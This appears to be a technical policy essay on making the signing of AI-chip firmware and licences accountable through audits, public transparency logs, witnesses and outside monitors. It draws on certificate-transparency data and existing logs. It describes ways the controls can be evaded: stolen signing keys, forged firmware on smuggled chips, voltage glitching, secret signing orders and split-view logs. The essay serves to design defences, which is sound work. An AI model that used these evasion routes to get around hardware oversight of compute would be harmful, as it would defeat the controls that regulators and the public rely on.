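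The chip's boot code can perform the check at every start, whatever tool the owner used. How well this works depends on which part of the boot code does it. If the maker can update that part, it could release an update that removes the check, although that update would itself need a log entry to pass the existing check. An owner with a forged image might avoid needing a log entry by writing the image directly into the chip's storage, if the first code to run at power-on checks only for a signature. Google's demo puts the check in a bootloader, but its designers expect a production system to put it in mask ROM, memory permanently fixed at the factory, or somewhere similarly secure.

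Designers could not add a log check to the mask ROM of chips already sold. They could add one to new chips, but those may run for years while witnesses close down or replace their keys. A designer could store one long-lived key in the chip to verify updated lists of witnesses. But whoever held the matching signing key could then name nine false witnesses, so someone would have to oversee that signer too. Physical attacks are also a risk. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a proposal for hardware that checks what work AI chips do, describes an attacker who disturbs a chip's voltage at the moment it checks a signature. On an unprotected chip this can let unsigned firmware start, and the same attack could presumably skip a log check.

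A third party that verifies attestations can also require logged firmware. The chip reports the hash of the firmware it is running, and the verifier checks that the hash is in the log before granting the chip's request. In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a service that runs AI models on Apple's own servers, a user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose reported software matches a release in a public log. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a similar check for a system that processes data from many users' devices. Before accepting a server's attestation, the devices can require proof that the log contains an endorsement of the server's software, including its firmware. The proof is the log operator's signature, so the devices still have to trust the operator with one key.

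For AI chips, the licence signer could be the verifier. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence name a minimum firmware version, which would force owners to install updates. The signer could likewise refuse a licence to any chip that had not attested to logged firmware. But a chip running forged firmware without a licence check would never need another licence. Apple's rule works because a server in its cloud has nothing to do without users' requests. The owner of a smuggled chip can train a model on it without a verifier's approval. A verifier also depends on the part of the chip that writes the report. If someone with the firmware key can change that part, forged firmware could report the hash of the genuine version.

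Logging is voluntary unless at least one of these places requires proof of it. Suppose a thief copies the firmware key, uses it on his own laptop to sign a version without the licence check, and loads that version onto 500 smuggled chips. The chips check only for a valid signature, so they start. The thief never submits anything to the log. Monitors could match every entry to a genuine release, and the witnesses could all be honest, without anyone learning of the 500 chips.

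### Logs in use in 2026

Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* describes a log of this voluntary kind. It covers factory images, the complete system software Google publishes for its phones, from the Pixel 6 onwards. Each entry contains the image's build fingerprint, a readable string that identifies the version, and a digest of the data that Android verifies at startup. It is up to the phone's owner to check the log, by extracting both values with Google's tools and looking them up. Google argues that a thief with the signing key would still be caught, because adding an entry to the log is a separate process from signing. That makes an attack harder, but an owner who never checks the log gets little direct benefit. The broader aim, according to Google's *Binary Transparency*, is to let people trace software to its source even when an adversary may have the signing keys.

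Sigsum, a free and open-source project, provides logs that any software publisher can use. An entry contains the checksum of a signed file, a hash of the signer's public key, and the signature. The publisher keeps the file. Each entry is 128 bytes, so a year of weekly licences for a million chips would take up less than 7 GB. The program that receives a file checks the logging proof against its own list of trusted logs and witnesses. Sigsum cannot make any program do this, so enforcement depends on whoever writes the software that installs the file.

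Apple's log is the closest parallel to one for AI chips, because it covers data-centre hardware that runs AI models. It records measurements (hashes) of all the code that runs on the servers, and users' devices do not send data to a server whose software is not in the log. Apple promised to publish each software image within 90 days of its log entry, or sooner if the relevant updates came out first. The images include low-level firmware in readable form. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers tools that let researchers verify the log's consistency, download the software for each release and run it on a Mac. But Apple signs the server software and also writes the device software that checks it. If an order compelled Apple to change both, it could bypass the log, though a changed device update would be hard to hide if it went to every user.

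The Armored Witness is a small open-source device that countersigns other organisations' logs, and its own firmware releases go into a log too. transparency.dev reports that the device verifies its whole boot chain, from mask ROM to the running software, so here enforcement happens on the device. Custodians had 15 of these single-purpose devices when transparency.dev published its post. That is a small test for a method that would have to work on millions of complex processors, but it does show that the method has been built and deployed. transparency.dev also lists a firmware log for F-Secure's Armory Drive.

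All 15 devices belong to a network run by one Google team, TrustFabric. The post acknowledges that this gives the network a single "reputational unit" and calls for more independent operators. In the split-view calculation, these 15 witnesses may count for less than 15 run by separate organisations.

The wider witness network was still being built in 2026. Its shared lists name the logs that witnesses should follow, and a witness stores only the states of those logs, not the signatures in them. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes one participant as a trial system with "decent odds of encountering bugs". IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* offers a testing witness, with support promised until December 2029, and a staging one. In April 2026 transparency.dev listed a working staging witness from TrustFabric, while the team was still preparing its production witness. Sigsum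 has added support for the shared lists to its own witness tools. Countersignatures from these witnesses matter only to software that requires them. A chip maker would probably want contracts with several witness operators before it shipped chips that would not start without their countersignatures.

### What a thief or a secret order could achieve

The strongest case for a log assumes that every chip requires proof that its firmware was logged, and that the owner cannot bypass this check. A thief with the firmware key can still sign an image on his own machine. But chips will run it only if he logs it, and then the maker's monitor will find a release that the maker never made. transparency.dev likewise argues that, for software in general, a thief would need to log the illicit release publicly as well as steal the key.

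A mandatory log would also guard against an employee who signs a licence and then deletes its entry from the signer's own records, where an audit sample could no longer find it. The licence would not work without an entry in the log, and that entry would be permanent. A program could compare every entry with the approval files, so the signer's staff or an auditor would not need to rely on a sample. If the program ran every hour, it could find a bad week-long licence while a chip was still using it.

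A government that ordered a secret signature would also have to order a log entry. To hide the entry, it would need the log's operator to show different versions of the log to different people (a split view). With six countersignatures required from nine witnesses, it would also need at least three witnesses to cooperate. If the nine were in different countries, the government probably could not legally compel enough of them. It might accept exposure and go ahead anyway, but many such operations are worthwhile only while the target is unaware of them, so the prospect of a permanent public entry could deter the government from giving the order.

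This protection works better for firmware than for licences. A second firmware image labelled version 8 with a different hash would stand out in the log, but a licence signed for a hidden purpose would look like every other licence.

Requiring several signers gives some of the same protection. Petrie and Aarne propose that a chip accept an update only if *k* of *n* named parties have signed it, with more signatures for bigger changes. Unlike a log, this can stop a thief with one key before any chip runs his firmware. It would not reveal a signature that *k* parties had agreed to keep secret, as a log would, so a chip could require both.

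### What an entry cannot show

A log entry shows that someone used the key to sign a particular file, but not whether they should have signed it. The IETF draft states that logs do not prevent mis-issuance and only allow interested parties to detect it. Witnesses do not help with this because they never examine the contents of entries. According to transparency.dev, a witness to a firmware log could not tell whether the firmware was legitimate.

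Someone has to know which entries belong in the log. If the signing key is stolen, the maker can recognize releases that aren't its own and has every reason to object to them. But if a secret order forces the maker to sign a release, it may be legally barred from saying so. Outsiders would see only a hash, a version number and a valid signature. The signer could make the entry look even more ordinary by putting the hidden function in the release that everyone receives and having it act only on devices with certain IDs.

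Google's demo design covers the case where an intruder alters the source code before the build, and the normal process then signs and logs the altered firmware. The log later helps establish which builds contained the change. It can also support automatic detection if the builds are reproducible, meaning that independent people who compile the published source get exactly the same file. If the builds are not reproducible, someone has to examine the firmware by hand. Both methods require access to material that a chip maker may want to keep secret.

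Google makes a larger claim for its Pixel log. It says it audits the code before publishing an entry, so an owner who finds an image in the log can trust that the image passed those audits. But the entry contains no evidence of an audit, so the owner has to rely on Google's account of its own procedures, as they would without a log.

### Signatures outside the log

Showing that the signer has not signed anything else is harder still. Petrie and Aarne point out that a party can prove it signed an update by producing the signature, but that proving it did not sign one would "probably require hardware-backed evidence from all devices that contain the private key". A log does not solve this problem, because it contains only what people have submitted to it.

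A chip that requires proof of logging would reject firmware with an unlogged signature. The key holder could still prepare a signature in secret, keep it for a crisis, and log it minutes before loading the firmware. Everyone could then see the signature, but perhaps too late to stop a shutdown of the targeted chips. Unlogged signatures would also work on older chips that accept the same key but don't check for proof of logging. At first, that would include every AI chip already sold.

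For hardware-backed evidence, each HSM could keep an internal count of its signatures and sign that count with a key of its own. If the counts added up to 412 and the log had 412 matching entries, those devices would have signed nothing else. The total has to cover every HSM that has ever held the firmware signing key, including backups and retired units. It would not include signatures made with a copy of the key on a thief's laptop, and the signer may not know that the copy exists.

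## The case for monitoring by outsiders

A thief who signs firmware on his own laptop leaves evidence in the forged file and on the chips that run it. An auditor at the signer's office or a witness to the log would not look in those places, but monitors can. Monitors are outsiders who search for signatures that should not exist, by reading the log, taking firmware apart, testing chips or following up leaks.

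The best argument for outside monitors is that they are independent of the signer. An auditor relies largely on the signer's records and is often paid by the signer. A monitor who buys a chip second-hand and reads its firmware needs neither the records nor the money. If the firmware carries a valid signature but the log has no entry for it, someone has used the key outside the rules, even if the signer's managers deny it. Anyone with the file, the public key and a copy of the log can confirm the finding. One honest monitor is enough for this, and the signer cannot prepare for an inspection by someone it doesn't know about.

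### Four kinds of monitoring

Reading the log requires fewer resources than any other kind of outside monitoring, and only an internet connection if the log is public. If chips refuse firmware that isn't in the log, reading it can reveal an unauthorised signature made inside the signing authority or with a stolen key, and sometimes a secret order.

Analysts need the firmware image itself, in readable form. They translate the machine code into something closer to a programming language, then search it for bugs and hidden functions or compare it with the previous version. This is the main way outsiders can find a flaw or back door in firmware that the right people approved.

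If the source code is public, analysts can also rebuild the firmware. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* describes a log for the USB Armory, a small open-source computer, in which each entry identifies a version of the source, the build tools and the hash of the resulting firmware. Anyone can run those tools on that source and compare hashes. *verify build*, a tool for the Armored Witness, does the same for that device's firmware and keeps the files from failed builds for inspection. A match shows that nobody altered the program between the published source and the signature. Rebuilding would not reveal a back door in the source itself, but reviewers could look for one by reading the code.

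Field sampling tests chips in use. The monitor requests a firmware attestation from a chip, or reads the chip's storage with separate equipment, and looks up the firmware's hash in the log. Either method requires the consent of whoever holds the chip, or a law that makes consent unnecessary. Sampling can reveal forged firmware and versions signed secretly for one customer, even if nobody logged them.

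Suppose inspectors can reach 100,000 chips, of which 500 run forged firmware. A random sample of 600 would include at least one of these about 95% of the time. If a government had targeted only 50 chips, the chance would fall to 26%. Inspectors would then do better to test a few chips at every customer. Smuggled chips are harder to sample because they are not on any list. Monitors would have to get them from customs seizures or second-hand dealers.

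Forged firmware may attest falsely, so it is safer for a monitor to read the firmware's storage directly. Even then, the monitor assumes that the chip's circuits match their design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on how states could check each other's AI development, lists comparing a scanned chip with its design files among the unsolved research problems.

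The web already has something like field sampling. When a certificate authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed promise to add it, typically within 24 hours. Browsers accept the promise without checking that the log's operator kept it, so a dishonest operator could leave out a certificate that browsers trust. Google therefore collects some of these promises from Chrome users who have opted in and checks that the certificates are in the logs. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, modelled the system with an automated proof tool. In the model, ordinary Certificate Transparency could identify wrongdoers only if the log was honest, and checks like Google's removed that condition. Having people compare their copies of the log did not remove it, because a certificate missing from every copy causes no disagreement between them.

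Outside monitors can search for leaked keys in public code, files dumped by ransomware gangs and similar places. To test a suspected private key, a monitor signs any message with it and checks the signature against the signer's public key. If the signature verifies, the key is genuine, and the signer doesn't need to confirm it. Researchers have found real firmware keys in leaked files. Finding a key shows that the signer failed to protect it, and sometimes that the signer concealed the leak, but these searches can't detect a stolen key that the thief keeps private.

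Whistleblowers could in principle reveal any of the six failures, including a secret order or a leak that managers are hiding. They need legal protection and a safe way to report. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but cannot say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A secret signature might involve only two HSM operators and a manager. If a government had ordered it, telling anyone might be a crime.

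### How completely monitors read the web's logs

Most website owners check certificate logs through services that copy the logs and return the certificates for a given site name. In 2018, Li, Lin and colleagues found in *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* that even the smallest set of logs covering the certificates Chrome would accept grew by about 5 million records, or 28 GB, a day.

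The team studied 88 logs and five search services. It searched each service for the certificates of 6,000 websites drawn from the million most popular, and got 3,000,431 results, or 580,670 certificates without duplicates. Nobody has a full list of a site's certificates, so the team pooled the five services' results and counted what each one lacked. The true gaps may be larger, since all five could have missed the same certificate.

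Sun, Lin and colleagues searched six services every day for 52 days in early 2020 for *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, a follow-up presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024. The trial covered 3,996 sites and 964,050 certificates. They counted a certificate as missed if a service failed to return it on any day when it should have. This test is stricter than a single search, so the 2020 percentages in the table are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

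| Service | Missed, top 1,000 sites, October 2018 | Missed, sites ranked 500,001 to 1,000,000, January 2019 | Missed at least once in 52 days, 2020 | Days until nearly all delayed certificates appeared, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 0.8% | 8.4% | 6 |
| Censys | 12.6% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 15 |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 0.9% | 32.2% | 2 |
| Google | 52.3% | 6.7% | 9.9% | 2 |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 6.0% | 65.7% | 3 to 4 |
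| Entrust | not tested | not tested | 64.5% | 34 |

No service returned every certificate for every site, and results were worst for the most popular sites, which have the most certificates. The services mostly failed to process or return records they had already fetched. Li and colleagues found 96.6% of the missing certificates in ten logs that crt.sh, SSLMate and Censys were all reading, so unread logs explained little of the problem. crt.sh had left some records unprocessed for more than a year. Google told the researchers that a single bug, which it fixed in July 2019, had caused about 86% of its gaps. SSLMate refused searches for four domains, including two of Amazon's, to protect the privacy of the companies' customers.

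The follow-up traced the gaps to 14 faults. Facebook's service lost results when a list ran to several pages. Facebook fixed that but capped each search at 10,000 results, oldest first, so a search for microsoft.com returned only expired certificates. SSLMate missed nearly 245,000 certificates because of internal errors on searches for two large sites. An attacker could exploit some of the faults. Entrust's search, for example, was case-sensitive, so a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" would not have appeared in a search for the ordinary spelling. Google replied that its service was not a monitor as the CT standard defines one, and that nobody should use it for deep security analysis.

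Sun and colleagues propose that site owners query several services and compare the answers. Their prototype took under three minutes and downloaded about 1.2 MB per site. This works only while enough services exist, and Google had suspended its service by the time the follow-up appeared.

The search service crt.sh, which missed the fewest certificates in 2020, has also deteriorated. Sectigo, the CA that runs it for free, says in *Revamping crt.sh* (2026) that its servers are constantly overloaded and copies of its 68-terabyte database freeze almost daily. Sectigo plans to rebuild the service but has given no date. In *Crt.sh seems down?*, a later thread on the forum of Let's Encrypt, another CA, users still call outages common. The operator of another free search tool says in *Crt.sh not updating* that the tool covers every log Chrome approves and runs only minutes behind.

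The logs caused some recent gaps in monitoring. In April 2025, Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, wrote in *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* (2025) that Cloudflare's monitor was about 100 million entries behind on one log. The operator limited how fast anyone could read the log, and Cloudflare was getting about 70 entries a second when it needed 120. That September, Ayer (2025) reported in *Wyvern 2025h2 and Sphinx 2025h2 get-entries outage* that most attempts to read two logs had failed for at least a day. During that time, the logs had accepted tens of millions of certificates that monitors could not read.

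Monitors also have to keep up with changes in how logs work. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that Let's Encrypt would close its original logs on 28 February 2026 and write only to a newer type. A monitor that could read only the original type would then stop seeing new entries from Let's Encrypt's logs.

A chip log would be far easier to read in full. A million chips with weekly licences would produce about 143,000 entries a day, roughly 1% of the 15 million new records a day that web monitors had to handle in 2022. Firmware releases would add a few more. Speed would still matter, because a monitor with crt.sh's six-day delay might not report a forged week-long licence until it had almost expired.

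### Who would recognise a bad entry

A monitor that reads every entry still needs a way to tell which ones are wrong. Treitz notes that a certificate monitor depends on its customer's knowledge for this. A bank, for example, knows which certificates it ordered, and it has reason to care because a criminal could use a false one to impersonate it.

Even an owner with the knowledge and motive to check a log can miss a bad entry. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's internet addresses without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare runs certificate logs and sells monitoring, but it learned of the certificates from outsiders. It found no evidence that anyone had misused them. iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue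 TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* quotes Cloudflare explaining that its system did not send alerts for numerical addresses, and that it had left alerts off for some domains because there were too many to review. According to Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, the monitoring service now filters out certificates that Cloudflare issued, so customers see only unexpected ones.

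Owners of AI chips could use similar software to match licences in the log against their own requests and spot any they never asked for, such as a licence for a chip stolen from their warehouse. But a forged licence usually benefits the person holding the chip, so a smuggler who buys one will not report it when it appears in the log. The forgery harms the regulator and the public, and only the regulator knows which licences it approved. If the regulator's own staff signed the bad licence, an outsider would need other evidence, such as export records showing that the chip should not be where it is.

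A cloud company that runs 50,000 chips has much to lose from a back door in their firmware, but a version number and a hash do not show whether a new release contains one. The company can at least check the log for a second image with the same version number. The site transparency.dev describes a similar check that anyone can make for packages in the programming language Go. To learn what the firmware does, the company would have to analyse the file or pay someone else to do so.

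Foreign governments whose companies depend on the chips have the skills to monitor the signer and probably the strongest motive. They may not publish what they find, since a secret flaw in a rival's chips is useful to an intelligence agency. Baker and colleagues also warn that third parties struggle to verify findings from national intelligence. Anyone could test a leaked key or an unlogged file with a valid signature, which would largely avoid that problem. Rival chip makers and university researchers have more reason to publish, but the rivals benefit from making the signer look bad, so others should check their claims too.

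### Paying for monitors and letting them in

Volunteers can read a small log, but analyzing firmware may take skilled people months for each major release. A free service can also suffer as demand grows, as crt.sh did while its owner maintained it on a "best-effort basis". Customers could pay instead. At the time of the follow-up study, Censys charged heavy users about 4 cents a search and SSLMate about 0.2 cents, and neither depended on audit fees from CAs. Both still missed more certificates in 2020 than crt.sh did, so payment did not ensure completeness. For chips, a few cloud companies could share the cost of a firmware laboratory. Their contract should require the laboratory to publish serious findings, because a private warning would protect only the subscribers.

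Even analysts with funding may not be allowed to examine the firmware. Software terms often forbid reverse engineering, and a chip maker could add such a ban to its firmware licence. Smugglers would ignore the ban, but a cloud company that depends on the maker for scarce chips would probably obey it, and a university's lawyers might stop a project before it began. A law could give people the right to test signed firmware in good faith, and prevent the maker from suing them or cutting off their supply. Sampling chips in the field also requires a right to enter the buildings that house them. If the Chip Security Act led to on-site audits, inspectors could read the firmware on a few chips during their visits.

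Even where the law allows outsiders to analyze firmware, encryption can prevent them from doing so. If the maker ships firmware that only the chip can decrypt, outsiders can hash the encrypted file, find it in the log and compare it with other customers' copies, but they cannot read the program. The law would have to require the maker to give a readable copy to approved laboratories or to the public. If only approved laboratories receive it, everyone else must trust their confidential review, as they must trust an auditor's. Publishing the firmware, as Apple has done with some of its server firmware, avoids this problem.

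Chip makers could object that readable firmware helps attackers and competitors. Unmitigated Risk's *Raising the Bar* partly answers this by arguing that automated tools can already find unknown flaws from the compiled program alone. Keeping the source secret therefore protects less than it used to, though the argument does not cover firmware that attackers cannot decrypt. The post also notes that firmware source is rarely public.

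Bug bounties, rewards for people who report flaws, would give analysts an income without requiring subscribers. But a maker that pays the bounty sets its terms, which may require the analyst to stay silent until the maker has fixed the flaw. Unmitigated Risk criticises a proposal from the UEFI Forum, an industry body for the firmware that starts computers, to wait 300 days after a report before telling customers. A maker that had put in a back door under government orders could also reject a report of it.

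A regulator or a group of chip buyers could fund the bounty instead, with a shorter wait. If the regulator is the signing authority, someone else would have to pay. The bounty could cover evidence of misconduct as well as bugs, including a leaked key, a signed file that nobody logged or a chip running forged firmware. A smuggler's technician would then have a reason to hand over such evidence.

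## The case for combining the three

The argument for combining audits, public logs and outside monitoring is that each covers something the others miss. Auditors examine a signer's offices, monitors examine chips and firmware, and a public log gives both a list of signatures that the signer cannot edit without detection.

Browser makers already demand audits and public logging from certificate authorities (CAs). Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires a full audit at least once a year, with no gaps, from the creation of a CA's key until the CA destroys it or Chrome stops trusting it. Since 15 June 2026, a CA must also put a draft of each certificate in a public log before issuing the certificate. Google previously only recommended this and allowed 24 hours for logging. Firefox has refused unlogged certificates on desktop computers since February 2025 (Keeler, *Certificate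 Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, 2025). The web still relies on site owners, volunteers and commercial services to monitor the logs.

### Six failures against three methods

The table applies the three methods to a chip signer. It assumes competent auditors, and monitors who can obtain chips and read their firmware.

| Failure | Periodic audit | Public log | Outside monitoring |
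|---|---|---|---|
| Weak key custody | Good: the auditor inspects the HSM, the backups and staff access | None: no improper signature exists yet | Poor: only a whistleblower would know |
| Stolen key used elsewhere | Poor: the auditor may find how the thief got in, but not what he signed | Good if chips demand proof of logging, otherwise none | Fair: someone may find the leaked key, a forged file or a chip running one |
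| Unauthorised signature made inside | Fair: a sample may include it, months later, if the record survives | Good if chips demand proof, because the entry is permanent | Fair: anyone can read the entry, but few people know what the signer approved |
| Approved firmware with a flaw or hidden function | Poor: the auditor checks that a review took place, not the code | Poor: the entry looks normal, though it identifies the file to examine | Good if analysts can read the firmware |
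| Secret signing for a chosen target | Poor: the managers who answer the auditor may be hiding it | Fair for firmware, where a second image stands out, and poor for licences | Fair: customers can compare firmware, but a licence looks like any other |
| Concealment | Fair: the auditor can read incident records and question staff | Poor: entries show when staff signed, not what managers knew | Fair: a leaked key or a whistleblower can expose it |

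Only an audit handles weak custody well, and only people who read the code handle a back door in approved firmware well. Dropping either method would leave one of these failures almost unchecked. No method handles a secret order well, especially one that concerns a licence.

### Reconciling three counts

Using all three methods achieves little if nobody compares their results. In one possible design, the HSM counts the signatures it makes, the log counts its entries, and the office that approves licences or firmware counts its authorisations. An auditor then checks that the three counts agree.

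Suppose a pilot scheme issues weekly licences to just over a thousand chips. After four weeks, the HSM's counter has risen from 18,640 to 22,852, so the HSM has made 4,212 signatures. The log has gained 4,209 entries and the approval office has 4,209 authorisations on file, which leaves three signatures unexplained.

The auditor first matches the entries to the authorisations by hash, because two errors can cancel out and leave the totals equal. One licence might have an entry but no approval, while another has an approval that nobody acted on. If every entry has its approval, the auditor looks up the three extra requests in the HSM's own records. *Audit Logging*, documentation from the HSM maker Entrust, describes how the device numbers and signs its records so that an auditor can detect a missing one.

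The explanation may be innocent. Staff might have signed a file twice after a network fault, in which case its hash will match an existing log entry. Or they might have made test signatures after maintenance, in which case they should be able to produce the test files. If nobody can produce the files, the auditor has to assume that someone holds valid signatures on unknown files. Unknown firmware is far more dangerous than an unknown licence, so the signer should use separate keys for firmware and licences, each with its own count. The maker might have to replace the firmware key, because the unknown firmware could carry any version number and raising the chips' rollback counter might not stop it.

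Moreau (2017), in *HSM's to be required for Code Signing Certificates*, suggested a similar check for the keys at the top of the internet's domain name system. Staff use those keys at regular ceremonies, where an HSM makes a known number of signatures. An intruder who controlled the laptop connected to the HSM might obtain extra signatures. Moreau argued that a signature count on the HSM's own display would let a witness rule this out, and said that the ceremonies lacked such a count.

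Some commercial HSMs can already count how often a key is used. Entrust's *Key Use Counting* describes an option that adds one each time a private key signs, decrypts or negotiates a shared secret. Staff have to turn it on before they create the key and cannot add it later. The option does not work when several modules work as a pool. Staff also read the count through the connected computer, which an intruder may control, so Moreau's separate display would be safer.

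The counts would still agree after two serious failures. If a thief uses a copy of the key in another device, the counter in the original HSM does not increase. If the approval office passes firmware with a back door, there is still one authorisation, one signature and one log entry.

Independent code review is the main defence against the back door. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, launched a review scheme called S.A.F.E. in 2023. It provides approved outside reviewers, continuous assessments and public reports, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. *OCP SAFE How To*, a guide from the security firm NCC Group, explains that the reviews don't give a pass or fail. A report shows that someone reviewed the firmware by a standard method, so buyers still have to read the findings.

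### Whether the layers multiply

Combining the three checks looks most effective when they fail independently, because their failure rates then multiply. Suppose, using invented rates, that an audit catches 40% of unauthorised signatures, the signer's own comparison of the log with its approvals catches 80%, and outsiders who read the log catch 50%. In that case, the share that escapes all three is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%.

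But two of these checks depend on the same log. If a signature is never logged and chips do not require proof of logging, neither the signer's comparison nor the outside readers will catch it. That leaves only the audit, which misses 60% of cases.

In practice, only some bad signatures would be in the log. If a share *u* is missing from it, the share that escapes detection is 0.06(1 − *u*) + 0.60*u*. When *u* is 10%, 11.4% escapes, nearly twice the 6% that escapes when every signature is logged. When *u* is 50%, 33% escapes. A clerk's mistake would usually go through the normal process and reach the log. A thief would keep his signatures out of the log if he could, so *u* could be close to 100% for deliberate misuse.

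The same arithmetic can help decide where to spend money. A second group of log readers as good as the first would cut the 6% to 3% but leave the 60% unchanged. Checking the log for firmware taken from chips in the field would cut the 60% to 48% even if it caught only 20% of cases. Making chips require proof of logging would do far more, because unlogged signatures would then not work.

Dung and Mai (2025) make the same point about AI safety techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the risk remains 10%. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour a less reliable technique if it fails for different reasons from the others.

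Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about using layers of checks to verify compliance with international AI agreements. They describe six layers, including chip features, sensors and whistleblower programmes, and call them "largely independent". They argue that a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself, although many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been rigorously tested. The three checks on a signer are weaker, because none covers every failure alone and two can depend on the same log.

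A check can also stop working without anyone noticing. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a service in which a user's phone connects to an AI server only after comparing the server's software with a log that another company keeps. That company is Cloudflare, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), one of two outside reviews. The other, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, found that the log check for some private files might fail silently. It gave a more serious rating to outsiders' inability to reproduce the server images, which made independent review harder. Reading the log could not have revealed a silent failure in the program that checks it, so someone had to examine the program.

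The log's operator needs examining too. Microsoft runs a public log of software signatures and says the same method works for firmware. The log currently covers a few of Microsoft's own services, including one that provides HSMs. IOActive's *Code Review & Dynamic Fuzzing of Microsoft's Signing Transparency* (2025) reports that reviewers found one medium-risk problem, which Microsoft resolved during the assessment.

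### Whether all three are worth having

Google has suggested that the web may eventually no longer need annual audits of CAs. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a new kind of website certificate. A CA would place a batch of certificates, potentially millions, in a hash tree and sign only the root. Each certificate would consist mainly of a proof that it is in the tree, so the CA could not issue one without also recording it. Google plans to open the system to more CAs in the third quarter of 2027. It also wants continuous public monitoring that "can replace the function of annual third-party audits". Mozilla, by contrast, will require more detailed audit reports from July 2027.

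For a chip signer, Google's argument justifies smaller audits, but not eliminating them. With a complete log, the auditor would no longer need to sample signatures, but would still need to inspect custody and read confidential evidence. The auditor could use the time saved for those two tasks and for checking the HSM's counter.

This also partly answers the objection about cost. Running three systems costs more than running one, but logging is cheap and reduces the auditor's work. Skilled firmware analysis is likely to be the largest expense, but no other method deals well with hidden functions, so dropping it would mean accepting that risk.

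Shared responsibility is a harder problem, because an auditor may assume that outsiders read the log while outsiders assume that the auditor has checked the approvals. Everyone can do a reasonable job and still leave a gap. Rules for certificate authorities (CAs) reduce this risk by giving particular parties duties with deadlines. D-Trust, for example, had to explain publicly why its audit letters were late. Google gives CAs 14 days to answer its questions, and a CA that misses a required follow-up to one incident must report that as a second incident.

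A chip scheme could assign duties the same way. The deadlines below are suggestions. The daily ones would let someone find a bad week-long licence before it expires.

| Who | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Approval office | Record the hash of each approved file where signing staff cannot edit it | Before signing |
| Signing staff | Log each signature | Before releasing the file |
| Signer's managers | Compare the three counts and publish any difference | Daily, with an explanation within 72 hours |
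| Paid monitor | Check new log entries against the approved hashes, and state publicly how far it has read | Within 24 hours of each entry |
| Firmware laboratory | Review each release and publish its findings | Summary before release, full report within 90 days |
| Auditor | Read the HSM's counter in person, repeat the comparison and inspect custody | Quarterly, with at least one unannounced visit a year |

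An audit seal could still make people careless. A certificate authority (CA) with a clean WebTrust report may display a seal, which some marketing presents as a mark of excellence. Unmitigated Risk argues that WebTrust is a minimum standard, and that CAs which treat it as their target are often the ones behind serious mis-issuance. The blog offers no figures, but the risk is plausible for chips. A cloud company that sees a seal on its supplier's website may decide not to pay for outside monitoring.

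The simplest remedy is to award no seal. The auditor could instead publish the three counts, any unexplained difference, and the date up to which the paid monitor had read the log. If nobody had read the log for two months, the auditor would state that on the first page of the report.

### A minimum version for existing chips

A signer could start without new AI chips by using a device that signs only logged files. Möller (2025) describes a working prototype on a small USB security device in *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey*. Staff first sign the file with an ordinary key and submit it to a log. The log returns an inclusion proof with witnesses' countersignatures. The device checks the proof, then signs the file with the key that chips trust. The chip receives an ordinary signature and does not have to check the log itself.

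Staff cannot quietly turn the rule off. The device computes its signing key from a built-in secret, the program it is running, the list of people allowed to submit files, and the list of trusted logs and witnesses. If anyone changes one of these, the device produces a different key, and chips reject its signatures. But replacing a witness that has closed down would also change the key, and if the device broke, its key would be lost. Chips would therefore need to trust several devices' keys from the start.

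The prototype takes about 15 seconds to make a signature of one common type. That delay hardly matters for firmware, but signing a million licences a week would keep about 25 devices busy day and night. Faster hardware is in development. The prototype also cannot yet make RSA signatures, another common type, which Möller says would be useful for secure boot.

This method suits licences best. In Petrie's design the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so an update could replace it with the new device's key. The firmware key is harder to replace, because chips already sold hold the maker's old public key in permanent memory and will accept anything the old private key signs. The maker could put the new key in chips it makes from now on without changing their design, but it would have to keep the old private key in an audited HSM with its counter turned on.

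This would make a useful minimum version when combined with the three counts, the named duties and outside review of firmware. Its main weakness is that it couldn't stop someone with a stolen copy of the old firmware key. Existing chips would run whatever the thief signed, and only leaks or tests of chips in the field might reveal it.

### A fuller version on new chips

New chips could close that gap by refusing to start firmware without proof of logging. They could also use a signature scheme that numbers every signature. In a stateful hash-based scheme, the private key is a large set of one-time keys, a counter records which ones the signer has used, and each signature includes the number of its one-time key. In the pilot scheme, anyone reading the log would see 4,209 entries numbered between 1 and 4,212 and could tell which three were missing without access to the HSM. The signer would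 still have a chance to explain the missing numbers, because a crash can also skip one.

The numbers would also help to expose a copied key. If a thief and the real signer used number 3,000 on different files, finding the thief's file would prove that something had gone badly wrong. Reuse is also dangerous in itself. An IETF draft on managing these keys warns that two signatures from the same one-time key can make forgery feasible. *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures*, from the American standards agency NIST, requires signers to keep such keys in hardware that cannot export them, so a signer would need separate keys in its spare modules instead of backup copies.

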